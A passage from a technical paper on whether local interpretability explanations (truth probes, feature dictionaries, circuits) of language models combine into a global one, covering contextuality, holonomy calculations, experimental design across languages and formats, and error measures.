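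*On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (Barbosa, 2014) gives a version that is easy to apply. The procedure removes any feature that belongs to only one context, drops any context that now lies inside another, and repeats. If this removes every feature, the cover is acyclic and consistent tables always combine. If the procedure stops while features remain, at least one consistent set of tables has no joint distribution. In the chain, the procedure removes $A$ and $C$, then $B$. In the triangle, it cannot start because every feature belongs to two contexts.

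A cyclic cover makes failure possible but not certain. For instance, if $A$, $B$ and $C$ are independent coin flips, the triangle has a joint distribution.

"Acyclic" is also a stronger condition than having no loop in the ordinary sense. *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* (2026) treats the triangle as the smallest of a family of hollow shapes central to Vorob'ev's proof. The next is a hollow tetrahedron, which has four features and a context for every three of them. Suppose each context allows only the four patterns with an even number of "yes" values, all equally likely. Any two features then take all four combinations of values equally often, so the tables are consistent. But the only assignment with an even number of "yes" values in every context is "no" for all four features. A joint distribution would have to give it probability 1, which is impossible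 because each feature is "yes" half the time. Its weight can be at most 1/4, so the contextual fraction is 3/4.

Every loop on the surface of a tetrahedron can shrink to a point, so a researcher who searched only for loops would miss this failure. *Contextuality in the Bundle Approach, n-Contextuality, and the Role of Holonomy* (2021) similarly concludes that contextuality does not follow directly from the topology of the cover. Barbosa's procedure is therefore a safer check than searching only for loops.

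### Features from one dictionary always have a joint distribution

If a researcher runs one feature dictionary on 1,000 texts and records which features are active on each, every text has a value for all three of $A$, $B$ and $C$. The share of texts with each combination of values is a joint distribution. The table for any pair of features can be computed from this distribution, so the contextual fraction of these tables is 0 for any dictionary and any model. *A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes* (2024) relies on the same fact, that if the largest context contains all the others, its table is the global distribution.

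Testing each pair on different texts does not help, because the result can then reflect how the researcher selected the texts. From a large corpus, a researcher could take one set of texts on which exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is active, a second set chosen the same way for $B$ and $C$, and a third for $C$ and $A$. If each feature in a pair is the active one in half of that pair's texts, the result is the table of three opposite pairs, with a contextual fraction of 1. One could do this with almost any three features.

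A contextuality test is therefore informative only if no single input has values for all the features, for example when each prompt contains two questions out of three. But a model's answer to one question may depend on which other question is in the prompt, in which case the tables are inconsistent and the basic theory does not apply.

### A contextuality test on BERT

Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem in a large test of BERT, an older transformer that predicts hidden words. Their template has two nouns and three adjectives. In one example, each prompt mentions an apple and a strawberry and then continues in one of three ways:

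- The ___ is red and the same one is round.
- The ___ is round and the same one is sweet.
- The ___ is sweet and the other one is red.

The three features are which fruit is red, which is round and which is sweet. Two pairs of these features always match, and the third pair is always opposite. Swapping the two fruits in the values of "round" gives the example with three opposite pairs.

BERT contributes only one number per prompt, the probability of "apple" after the two nouns' probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The zeros in the tables come from the words "same" and "other". Lo and colleagues prove that tables with these zeros have a contextual fraction of 1 whatever BERT predicts.

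The tables are almost never consistent, so Lo and colleagues use a criterion from earlier work that corrects for this. The contextual fraction must exceed the signalling fraction multiplied by twice the number of contexts. With three contexts and a contextual fraction of 1, the signalling fraction must be below 1/6. In this design, the signalling fraction equals the largest gap between the two nouns' probabilities in any of the three prompts. An example therefore passes if BERT gives each noun a probability between 41.7% and 58.3% in all three prompts.

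The researchers collected 866,108 pairs of nouns from Simple English Wikipedia, along with the five most frequent adjectives shared by each pair. Each pair yields 60 ordered choices of three adjectives, for a total of 51,966,480 examples. Of these, 77,118 (0.148%) passed.

Far more examples, 36,938,948 (71.1%), passed the criterion of another framework, Contextuality-by-Default. An example passes if the three differences between each feature's average values in its two contexts, measured on a scale from $-1$ to $1$, add up to less than 2.

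Neither count shows that BERT does anything unusual. A program that ignored the prompts and always gave each noun 50% would pass both tests every time. The contradiction is in the sentences, which cannot all be true if each adjective describes only one of the fruits.

The larger count has another problem. Lo and colleagues report that most examples lie near the cut-off of 2, and they suspect that BERT often picks the same noun in all three prompts with high probability. If it picks "apple" each time, the apple is the red fruit in one prompt and the strawberry is in another. This is plain disagreement between contexts about a single feature. But the example passes if BERT's confidence is the same in all three prompts and slightly below certainty, because the differences then add up to just under 2.

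Among the 1% of noun pairs with the most similar meanings, 0.50% of examples passed the stricter test. This is also unsurprising, because Lo and colleagues derive a formula in which BERT's preference depends on the difference between the vectors it uses for the two nouns, so nouns with similar vectors tend to get similar probabilities. But the distance between the vectors explained less than 1% of the variation in the signalling fraction across all examples, and only about 8% among the similar nouns.

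The study also concerns only BERT's output probabilities, not explanations of how BERT works, so even a convincing result would not have shown that such explanations fail to combine.

### A direction that reverses around a ring

Contradictions around a loop can also affect directions in activation space, which are closer to what interpretability researchers work with. Suppose that 12 regions form a ring and each overlaps only its two neighbours. Each region has one probe direction. All 12 directions lie in the same plane, and each is turned 15 degrees from the one before. Neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of $\cos 15° \approx 0.966$, and many researchers would conclude that they represent the same feature. But after 12 steps the direction has turned by 180 degrees, so it points the opposite way along the original line.

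If the probes have fixed signs, the problem is easy to see, because the similarity between regions 12 and 1 is $-0.966$. But some methods find only a line and leave the sign arbitrary. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the directions of greatest variation but doesn't fix their signs. A researcher using PCA might flip the direction in region 12 to match region 1, but that would make the similarity between regions 11 and 12 negative. Every flip changes the sign on two links, so the number of negative links stays odd and can never reach zero.

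The triangle fails for the same reason. Each of its three links requires opposite values, and three is an odd number.

No single direction works everywhere in the ring, since the directions in regions 1 and 7 are perpendicular. The reversal also rules out a more flexible global explanation, in which one feature's direction may change from region to region as long as neighbours match.

### Computing holonomy

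A region usually has several directions, and the researcher has to match all of them at once. Suppose two neighbouring regions $u$ and $v$ have $k$ directions each, and the $k \times n$ matrices $Z_u$ and $Z_v$ contain the coordinates of their $n$ shared inputs in each region. The transport from $u$ to $v$ is the orthogonal matrix $Q_{vu}$ (a rotation with or without a reflection) that minimises $\|Q_{vu}Z_u - Z_v\|_F$, where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Finding this matrix is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The solution is $Q_{vu} = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $Z_v Z_u^\top$.

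The holonomy of a loop is the product of the transports around it. For the ring,

$$h = Q_{1,12}\,Q_{12,11}\cdots Q_{3,2}\,Q_{2,1}.$$

If $h$ is the identity matrix $I$, every feature returns unchanged and there is no loop failure. In the example above, $k = 1$ and each transport is $1$ or $-1$. An odd number of them are $-1$, so $h = -1$.

Each region's coordinates are arbitrary, so a useful measure must not depend on them. An orthogonal change of coordinates in every region changes $h$ to $UhU^\top$, where $U$ is the change in the region where the loop starts, but leaves the distance $\|h - I\|_F$ the same.

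A graph of regions can contain a huge number of loops, but only some of them need testing. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* proves this with a spanning tree, a set of links that connects all regions without forming a loop. Starting from one region, the researcher moves outward along the tree and chooses coordinates in each new region that make the transport into it the identity. Adding any remaining link to the tree closes exactly one loop, and in the new coordinates that link's transport is the loop's holonomy. If the transports on all the remaining links are the identity, so is the holonomy of every loop in the graph.

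With $N$ regions and $E$ links, the tree uses $N - 1$ links, and each of the remaining $E - N + 1$ links requires one test. The ring requires one test, and a connected graph with 12 regions and 30 links requires 19.

To judge whether a distance is large, one can compare it with that of a random rotation. Because $h^\top h = I$,

$$\|h - I\|_F^2 = 2k - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(h),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(h)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation with $k \ge 2$, this sum is zero on average, so the root-mean-square distance is $\sqrt{2k}$. With 32 directions, the baseline is 8, and about 95% of random rotations lie between 7.75 and 8.25. A loop near the baseline preserves essentially nothing about the features it started with. Poorly estimated transports would have the same effect, so researchers also have to simulate what noise alone produces.

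Published scores use different scales. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* divides the distance by $\sqrt{2k}$, so a random rotation scores about 1. The paper gives the range as 0 to 1, but $h = -I$ has a distance of $2\sqrt{k}$, so the score can reach $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) divides by $2\sqrt{k}$, so a random rotation scores about 0.71.

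A single score can also hide a serious failure. If one feature out of 32 reverses and the others return unchanged, the distance is 2, only a quarter of the random baseline. The eigenvalues of $h$ would show the reversal, since one would be $-1$ and the rest 1. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis report the corresponding angles, but they allow only pure rotations as transports, to avoid spurious reflections. With one direction per region, the only pure rotation is the identity, so their rule would completely hide the reversal in the ring.

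### Calculations that give the same answer for every model

Some loop calculations can never detect a failure. Suppose each region has a number, such as a probe's accuracy, and each link records the difference between the numbers at its two ends. Around a loop of three regions, the differences are

$$(x_2 - x_1) + (x_3 - x_2) + (x_1 - x_3) = 0.$$

They cancel in the same way around any loop and for any model.

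The transports around any loop also cancel, multiplying to the identity, if each region $u$ has an invertible matrix $B_u$ that converts its coordinates into one shared system and the transport from $u$ to $v$ is $B_v^{-1}B_u$. This happens in the ring if each region keeps a second coordinate, perpendicular to its probe direction. The two coordinates describe the whole plane, so the transports only convert between complete descriptions of the same activations, and the reversal disappears. Linear coordinates can show holonomy only if each region discards part of the activations, so a nonzero result depends partly on how many directions the researcher keeps.

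As printed, the method that Sevetlidis and Pavlidis describe for image classifiers has this problem. For each step around a loop of inputs, the formula sets the two clouds of activations equal to each other before solving for the rotation that aligns them, so the best rotation is the identity for any network, apart from rounding error. The paper nevertheless reports that holonomy grows with loop size and correlates with robustness, so the code may differ from the printed formula. But the reported differences between settings are only a few times $10^{-7}$, close to the numerical floor of $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ that the paper gives for cases with no holonomy.

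Cohomology can mislead in the opposite direction. Schmid (2025), in *Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems*, treats nonzero cohomology classes as obstructions, but the dimension of the first cohomology group, $H^1$, is not the number of obstructions found in a model. Suppose each region has one number and each link requires the numbers at its ends to be equal. The dimension of $H^1$ is then the number of independent mismatch patterns on the links that no choice of numbers can produce. For a connected graph with $N$ regions and $E$ links, this is $E - N + 1$, the number of independent loops. With 12 regions and 30 links, it is 19 for any model.

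In the ring, a failure even lowers the dimension. Without a reversal, the mismatches always add up to zero, so patterns with any other sum are impossible and the dimension is 1. If one link requires opposite numbers instead of equal ones, every pattern is possible and the dimension is 0.

For probability tables, *Differential Geometry of Contextuality* (2022) likewise warns that a nonzero $H^1$ does not characterise contextuality. For transports, the dimension of $H^0$ is more useful. It counts the independent features that return unchanged around every loop, and is 1 for the ring without the reversal and 0 for the ring with it.

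## Choosing the model, the regions and the explanations

To test a trained transformer for gluing failures, an experimenter has to choose a model, a cover and an explanation class. Some choices make a failure impossible to find, and others guarantee one.

### The model

The main trade-off is between knowing the correct explanation and studying a model that people care about. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes Tracr, a tool that converts human-readable programs into transformer weights. The program is a complete global explanation, so the experimenter knows in advance how large the explanation class must be to rule out a failure. But findings on such models may not carry over to naturally trained transformers, according to the review. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) make the models more realistic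 by training networks to follow a chosen algorithm while preventing all other components from affecting the output. Someone designed the computation in both cases, so these models cannot show that gluing failures arise on their own. They are more useful for checking that a method can find a planted failure.

Large language models are the most relevant but the hardest to study. Outsiders cannot record the activations of closed models, and large open models are expensive to run. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) tested how eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters judge factual claims, and ran the two largest at reduced precision.

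Open models with a few billion parameters are a reasonable compromise because they were trained on ordinary text and are small enough for the many repetitions that controls require. Sharkey and colleagues also want a test model to have public training data and several copies trained from different random seeds. Comparing the copies would show whether a failure is an accident of one training run.

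Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Ahmad and colleagues measure each model's AUROC, the probability that a random true claim gets a higher score than a random false one (guessing gives 0.5). The AUROC of the models' own verdicts was higher in English than in the other seven languages, by 0.116 and 0.130 in the two smallest models but by at most 0.040 in the other six. A gluing failure between languages in a 3-billion-parameter model would therefore be weak evidence of how common such failures are in larger models.

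### The regions

The simplest way to define regions is by labelled attributes, such as the language and format of a text. The experimenter can fix these before recording any activations and can write inputs for every combination. Every combination is necessary, even if a smaller set would include each language and format. For example, a set of only English statements and French dialogue leaves out English dialogue and French statements, which are half of the inputs in the four-region example.

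Regions defined only by task usually don't overlap. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes on nine tasks, ranging from statements about cities to three-step arithmetic. No input belongs to two of these tasks, so the explanations for any two tasks agree trivially. Prompt templates have the same problem, because a statement preceded by "Is the following correct?" is a different input from the statement alone. Tasks and templates are still useful if the experimenter combines them with another attribute.

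Languages can overlap when people mix them. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trains one probe on Hindi and another on English, then tests both on Hinglish, a mix of the two languages.

Using clusters of activations as regions can determine the result, even though clusters may seem more objective than human labels, because the explanations depend on the same activations. In one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Poulis and colleagues found that true and false statements about cities form clearly separate clusters. If an experimenter used these as regions, every input in a region would have the same truth value, and a constant would explain it. Clusters can also guarantee that local explanations fail to combine. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so with enough clusters a linear explanation fits each one even though none fits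 the whole curve. An experimenter who uses clusters should compute them on separate inputs and repeat the clustering in every null model.

### Why the regions should form a ring

As in the product example, two binary attributes give four regions, and every input belongs to exactly two of them. The regions overlap in a ring, from English to statements to French to dialogue and back to English.

Regions arranged in a chain or tree cannot reveal a loop failure. For probability tables, this follows from Vorob'ev's theorem. For transports, we can choose coordinates that make every link in a chain or tree the identity. In a ring of four regions, we can do this for three of the links, and the fourth then shows whether features return unchanged after going around the ring.

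A chain can still reveal failures that come from a restricted explanation class. The product example fails even without the dialogue region, because English and French already contain all inputs. Another advantage of the ring is that two independently fitted explanations apply to every input. In the chain of English, statements and French, only one explanation applies to each dialogue input, so there is no second explanation to compare it with.

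A third binary attribute, such as negation, would give six regions, 12 overlapping pairs and seven independent loops. It would also increase the number of cells from four to eight, and each cell needs enough inputs. If two probes agree on 95% of an overlap, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 50 test inputs and 1.7 with 600.

Transports also need large overlaps. Ahmad and colleagues fitted rotations between languages using 750 claims and activations with at least 3,072 dimensions. They note that the data determine each rotation only in the directions that the claims' activations span. This barely affected their results, because the remaining directions carried at most 1.7% of a new activation. It could matter more in a loop test, where arbitrary rotations in those directions would look like holonomy. Reducing each region to a few dozen directions before fitting the transports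 avoids this problem.

### The explanations

The experimenter should fit each local explanation independently, with the same method and the same size limit. If the French probe starts from the English probe's weights, for instance, the two may agree only because they started from the same weights. Where regions overlap, each explanation also needs its own training sample, so that the two don't learn from the same inputs.

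The size limit can change the result even when it hardly affects accuracy within a region. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) trains a probe on prompts that ask for a "Yes" or "No" answer and applies it to prompts that ask for "A" or "B". When the penalty on large weights was made 100 times weaker, the AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82 on the original prompts, but from 0.82 to 0.73 on the new ones. The experimenter should fix the penalty before seeing any results, because choosing it afterwards could make the same model look consistent or inconsistent.

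**Linear probes** are the best class for a first experiment because the best global fit can be computed exactly. Logistic regression, a standard way to train probes, minimises a convex loss, so any local minimum is also global. If the best probe on the pooled data fits poorly, a better search would not help. This guarantee covers the loss but not the number of misclassified inputs, which is much harder to minimise, so the experimenter should report both.

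Probes detect correlations, and as Sharkey and colleagues point out, a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the model's output. A gluing failure for probes would therefore limit what a person can read from the model by simple means, but it would not prove that the model computes the quantity differently in different regions.

**Feature dictionaries** cover many concepts at once, but the experimenter has to match features across dictionaries before comparing them. Most dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders, networks whose features vary even between training runs on the same data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, trained from different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. The size limit also affects how many features match. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*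 (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in another run when the dictionary had 512 features, but only 54.5% did when it had 32,768.

A low match rate between an English and a French dictionary therefore means little unless we know the match rate between two English dictionaries. Comparing individual features may also be too strict. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted two features as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Some features almost never reappeared, but together they spanned similar subspaces in every run. But similar directions can have different effects, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing how matched features affect the output.

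**Circuits and causal models** are closest to the model's mechanism, but a global one is much harder to search for. A graph with 1,000 edges has about $10^{85}$ subgraphs of exactly 50 edges, so researchers have to use approximate searches, which can miss a global circuit that exists. Sharkey and colleagues add that a circuit can match the model well on average over a task but poorly on individual inputs, so even the local explanations may not hold at a strict tolerance. With causal models, the experimenter has to restrict the alignment map, because an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm fit.

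### A running example with truth probes

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether one linear probe can distinguish true from false claims in two languages and two formats. The model is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and 3,072-dimensional activations. All other numbers in this example are illustrative.

The experimenter writes 2,000 claims about the locations of cities, half of them true, and puts each claim into a statement and a dialogue, in both English and French. An English statement is "The city of Paris is in France." In the matching dialogue, one speaker asks which country Paris is in and another answers, "It is in France." Each combination of format and language is a cell of 2,000 inputs, which gives 8,000 inputs in total.

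Existing datasets are a useful starting point but may be too small. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) translated the first 50 statements of each of their datasets into German, and a native speaker checked the translations. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) has larger datasets, which a language model translated and people checked for quality. Claims built from short templates about cities are easier to check because most of the text is the same in every claim.

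Each cell belongs to two regions, so the experimenter divides the claims into three groups to keep probes with overlapping regions from training on the same claims. The English and French probes train on 700 claims, the statement and dialogue probes train on another 700, and the remaining 600 are for testing. All four forms of a claim stay in the same group, as do all claims about the same city. Each probe trains on 1,400 inputs, two for each of its 700 claims.

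A probe has the form $v \cdot h + b$ and classifies an input as true if this is positive. The activations have more dimensions than there are training inputs, so a linear probe with no limit on its weights could almost certainly fit any labels for 1,400 inputs, and even for the 2,800 obtained by pooling one training group over all four cells. The experimenter therefore limits the length of $v$ and measures errors only on the test claims. A direct limit is better than the penalty on large weights in many software packages, which has less effect as the dataset grows and so, at the same setting, would allow the pooled probe larger weights than the local ones.

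The choice of layer can also decide the outcome. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements in layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but the problem disappeared in the middle layers. To choose a layer, the experimenter could follow Bürger and colleagues and compare the variance between true and false statements with the variance within each group. This comparison should use separate pilot claims from all four cells, so that the choice of layer doesn't favour any region.

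Before looking at the test data, the experimenter registers these choices:

| Choice | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Activations | Layer 16, last token of the input |
| Regions | English, French, statement, dialogue |
| Explanation class | $v \cdot h + b$, with a limit on the length of $v$ set on pilot claims |
| Tolerance | At most 10% of test inputs misclassified in any cell |
| Agreement | Two probes classify at least 90% of their shared test inputs the same way |
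| Smallest excess error that counts | 5 percentage points |
| Surface baseline | A classifier that sees only the words |

Under the no-failure hypothesis, one probe in this class stays within the tolerance in all four cells. Under the gluing-failure hypothesis, every local probe stays within the tolerance and agrees with its neighbours, but the best global probe exceeds the tolerance and is at least 5 points worse than the worst local probe. If a local probe exceeds the tolerance or two neighbours disagree, the result is not evidence for or against a gluing failure.

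A failure is possible even though truth itself means the same thing in every cell. For each cell, let $d$ be the mean activation of true inputs minus the mean activation of false ones. A probe gives true inputs a higher average score in that cell only if $v \cdot d > 0$. Suppose the four differences are equally long and lie in one plane:

| Cell | Angle of $d$ |
|---|---|
| English statement | 0° |
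| English dialogue | 90° |
| French dialogue | 180° |
| French statement | 270° |

The English probe can point at 45°, which is within 45° of both differences in its region. The dialogue, French and statement probes can similarly point at 135°, 225° and 315°. If the four cells have the same centre and the activations vary little around their means, every local probe works and agrees with its neighbours. But no $v$ has a positive product with differences at both 0° and 180°, so there is no global probe.

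Neighbouring probes give their shared inputs scores with the same sign, so no signs flip around the ring and the holonomy of these probes is the identity. A loop test alone would miss this failure, so the experimenter also has to search for a global probe directly.

Existing evidence makes a global probe more likely than this arrangement. Bürger and colleagues found one direction that separates true statements from false ones, whether affirmative or negated. It also worked on German translations of the statements, but they did not test it on dialogue.

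### Common errors and their symptoms

If the English and statement probes both train on the same English statements, they can agree without having learned anything about truth. Retraining them on randomly assigned labels can check for this. Suppose half of each probe's training data is shared, each probe is the difference between the two class means, and activations vary equally in all cells. The two probes' scores then have a correlation of about 0.5, so the probes agree on about two-thirds of new inputs. With separate data and independent random labels, they would agree on half.

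**Leaks between languages.** City names are often the same in English and French, so a probe might memorise pairs such as Paris and France in one language and reuse them in the other. To prevent this, Ahmad and colleagues put every translation of a claim on the same side of the train-test split. A classifier trained only on the words can reveal remaining leaks. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), one such classifier trained on statements about cities scored 0.35 on their negations, where 0.5 is chance, because it had memorised pairs whose labels were reversed in the test set. In the running example, a claim keeps its label in translation, so a leak would push the score above chance.

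**A region can be too broad.** If the English probe does as well on French as the French probe does, the local explanation is already global. The result is "no failure", but using this cover does not test whether different explanations combine.

A probe can score well by detecting an attribute that predicts the label. For example, if most dialogues contained false claims, a probe for false claims could score well by detecting dialogue. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) demonstrated this problem with probes meant to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests. A probe trained on benchmark questions and casual requests misclassified 94.5% of requests that had the format of a benchmark question. Training on all four combinations of purpose and format reduced this to 7.2%.

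Devbunova's result also shows why poor transfer does not prove a gluing failure. The first probe failed on a new combination, but another linear probe worked on all four combinations. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) similarly reports that detectors trained on English did much worse in other languages, but training on several languages together largely restored their performance.

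**Separate centring.** Poulis and colleagues subtract the mean activation of each training set before fitting a probe. This is harmless for a single region, but subtracting a different mean in each region effectively gives each one its own value of $b$. A global probe that does the same implicitly uses region labels, which can be detected because its error rises when the same mean is subtracted from every input.

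Ahmad and colleagues found that one model's tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, silently discarded non-Latin characters. If a probe performs at chance in only one language, missing characters may be the reason. Converting the tokens back into text before recording activations shows whether any were lost.

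## Measuring agreement and searching for a global explanation

After registering the cover, the explanation class and the thresholds, the experimenter can begin measuring. *Sheaves as a Framework for Understanding and Interpreting Model Fit* (2021) proposed comparing a statistical model's fit on subsets of the data with its fit on all the data. A test for gluing failures also has to check whether neighbouring explanations agree where they overlap, because a poor global fit means something different when they contradict each other.

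### Local error and disagreement

Let $g_i$ be the explanation of region $U_i$, and let $y(x)$ be the correct value for input $x$. In the running example, $y(x)$ is whether the claim is true. The error of an explanation $g$ in a cell $c$ with $n_c$ held-out inputs is the share of inputs it gets wrong:

$$e(g,c) = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{x \in c} \mathbf{1}[g(x) \neq y(x)].$$

The local error $E_i$ is the larger of $g_i$'s errors in its two cells, because an average over cells could hide a failure. In the product example, a linear threshold that is right in three of the four cells has an average error of 25% but is wrong about every input in the fourth.

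The second measurement is how often two neighbouring explanations differ on the $n_{ij}$ test inputs they share:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_{ij}}\sum_{x \in U_i \cap U_j} \mathbf{1}[g_i(x) \neq g_j(x)].$$

With two labels, two probes disagree on an input only if exactly one of them is wrong, so $D_{ij}$ is at most the sum of their error rates in that cell. If each probe is wrong on 4% of inputs, they disagree on at most 8% and will always pass a 90% agreement threshold. Comparing predictions adds information only when the error rates are larger or when the right answer is unknown, as with two feature dictionaries.

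### Agreement under interventions

Two explanations can make the same predictions and still describe different mechanisms. Suppose two coordinates of the activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both equal $+1$ on true claims and $-1$ on false ones. The English probe reads $h_1$ and the statement probe reads $h_2$, so they agree on every English statement. If the experimenter sets $h_1$ to $-1$ on a true claim and leaves $h_2$ unchanged, the English probe's output switches to "false" while the statement probe's output stays "true".

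To measure this, the experimenter fixes a list $A$ of interventions, applies each one to the activations $h(x)$ of every input in the overlap, and counts how often the explanations differ:

$$D^{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|A|\,n_{ij}}\sum_{a \in A}\;\sum_{x \in U_i \cap U_j} \mathbf{1}\big[g_i(a(h(x))) \neq g_j(a(h(x)))\big].$$

A probe meant only to read truth from ordinary activations doesn't have to pass this test, but a circuit does, because it is a claim about which parts of the model produce the output.

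For circuits, the result depends heavily on how the experimenter intervenes. Miller and colleagues re-evaluated a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Let $M$ be the full model's scores for the two names, and $F$ the scores after ablating everything outside the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right name that survives:

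$$\frac{F_{\text{Mary}} - F_{\text{John}}}{M_{\text{Mary}} - M_{\text{John}}} \times 100\%.$$

The original study reported a score of 87%. Other reasonable ways of ablating gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Two circuits with the same average score can therefore fail on different prompts, so the experimenter should compare them prompt by prompt.

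Some ablations could even create a gluing failure. Mean ablation replaces each activation outside the circuit with its average over a reference set. Miller and colleagues point out that this removes only information that varies within that set. If the reference set is entirely English, the averages still encode that the text is English, and the circuit works without any component that detects the language. With a mixed reference set, the same circuit loses this information and may fail. The global circuit would therefore face a harder task if it were tested with mixed averages while the English and French circuits were tested with averages from their own languages, so all three need the same reference set.

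### Joint, global and excess error

The third measurement is how well a single explanation can fit several regions together. For a group $S$ of regions, the joint error is

$$E_S = \min_{g \in G}\; \max_{c \text{ in } S}\; e(g,c),$$

where $G$ is the explanation class and $c$ runs over all cells in the group. In practice, the experimenter chooses $g$ on training data and estimates its errors on test data.

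Adding a region to a group can't lower this minimum. If one explanation fits all regions within tolerance, it also fits every smaller group, so fitting all regions first saves work, and smaller groups are needed only to locate a failure. Four regions form 11 groups of two or more, but these require only five different fits. English and French together contain all four cells, as do statement and dialogue, and every group of three includes one of these pairs, so all these groups share one fit with the full set. The other four pairs contain three cells each and need their own fits. With a larger cover, checking pairs is not enough, because when the class is restricted, Helly's theorem allows large failures that appear only in bigger groups.

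The global error $E_{\text{all}}$ is the joint error of all regions. Ordinary logistic regression minimises the average loss, so it may fit one cell poorly to fit the other three better. The experimenter should instead minimise the largest of the four cells' losses, and fit the local probes the same way. The maximum of several convex functions is convex, so this search also reaches the true minimum.

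The last measurement is the excess error,

$$\Delta = E_{\text{all}} - \max_i E_i.$$

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for $\Delta$. The experimenter draws cities at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many cities as the original, then recomputes all errors and $\Delta$. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the $\Delta$ values form the interval. The experimenter draws whole cities because claims about the same city tend to succeed or fail together. The interval reflects only the choice of test claims, so the experimenter should also refit all probes on other training claims to see how much $\Delta$ changes.

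Both terms of $\Delta$ are maxima of noisy error estimates, so on average they are slightly too high. For example, if the true error is 5% everywhere and each cell has 600 test inputs, the standard error in each cell is 0.9 percentage points. If the estimates are independent, the largest of the global probe's four cell errors is on average 0.9 points too high, and the largest of the local probes' eight is 1.3 points too high. Most of this bias cancels, leaving $\Delta$ about 0.4 points too small on average.

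### Three possible outcomes

The table shows invented results for the truth probes. All values except the intervals are percentages of test inputs or differences between such percentages. Each error is for the worst cell.

| Measurement | Regions disagree | Regions agree and combine | Regions agree and do not combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local error, English | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Local error, French | 8.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
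| Local error, statement | 6.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Local error, dialogue | 9.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Disagreement, English statements | 5.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Disagreement, English dialogue | **14.0** | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Disagreement, French statements | 6.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Disagreement, French dialogue | **13.0** | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Joint error, English and statement | 7.5 | 5.5 | **13.5** |
| Joint error, English and dialogue | **11.0** | 6.0 | **14.0** |
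| Joint error, French and statement | 8.5 | 6.5 | **14.0** |
| Joint error, French and dialogue | **12.0** | 7.0 | **14.5** |
| Global error | **15.5** | 7.5 | **31.0** |
| Excess error | 6.5 | 1.0 | 26.5 |
| 95% interval | 2.8 to 10.2 | −1.9 to 3.9 | 22.4 to 30.6 |

Bold values exceed the 10% limits for error or disagreement. The intervals come from a simple formula that treats the two errors in $\Delta$ as independent.

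Only the last column shows a gluing failure. In the first column, the global probe exceeds the tolerance and is 6.5 points worse than the worst local probe, but this should not be reported as a gluing failure because the dialogue probe disagrees with both of its neighbours. In the second column, one probe works everywhere, and the interval excludes an excess error of 5 points.

The last column is close to what a simple geometric model predicts. Suppose the activations in each cell vary around their class means with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and all cells have the same centre. The difference $d$ between the means for true and false claims has two parts. One has length 1 and is the same in all cells. The other is perpendicular to it, has length 5.8, and points to a different corner of a regular tetrahedron in each cell. If a unit probe direction $v$ has $v \cdot d = m$ in its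 worst cell, its error there is $\Phi(-m/2)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $-m/2$.

For two cells, the best direction has $m = 3.5$ and an error of 4%. For three cells, $m$ falls to 2.2 and the error rises to 14%. Over all four cells, the tetrahedron parts sum to zero, so no direction gains from all of them. The best probe then uses only the shared part, with $m = 1$ and an error of 31%. Truth is easy to read in every cell, and neighbouring probes agree, but even the best single probe misclassifies almost a third of the inputs in its worst cell.

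### Good local fits that disagree

*SEAM* (August 2026) reports a counterpart to the first outcome from outside interpretability, in an audit of models that predict a household's electricity use. The audit fitted a separate model for each season, using the time of day, the voltage and the reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing useful work) as inputs. With each of three software packages, the seasonal models explained on average more than 99.9% of the variance in held-out data from their own season.

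The next test compared neighbouring seasons at 30 points for each of three transitions: winter to spring, spring to summer, and summer to autumn. For two of the packages, the differences at all 90 points had a combined norm of 9.424 kilowatts. Because a norm grows with the number of points, the root mean square is more useful, and it is $9.424/\sqrt{90} \approx 1.0$ kilowatt per point. The third package gave almost the same result. If a system switched models at the end of winter, its prediction could jump by about that much.

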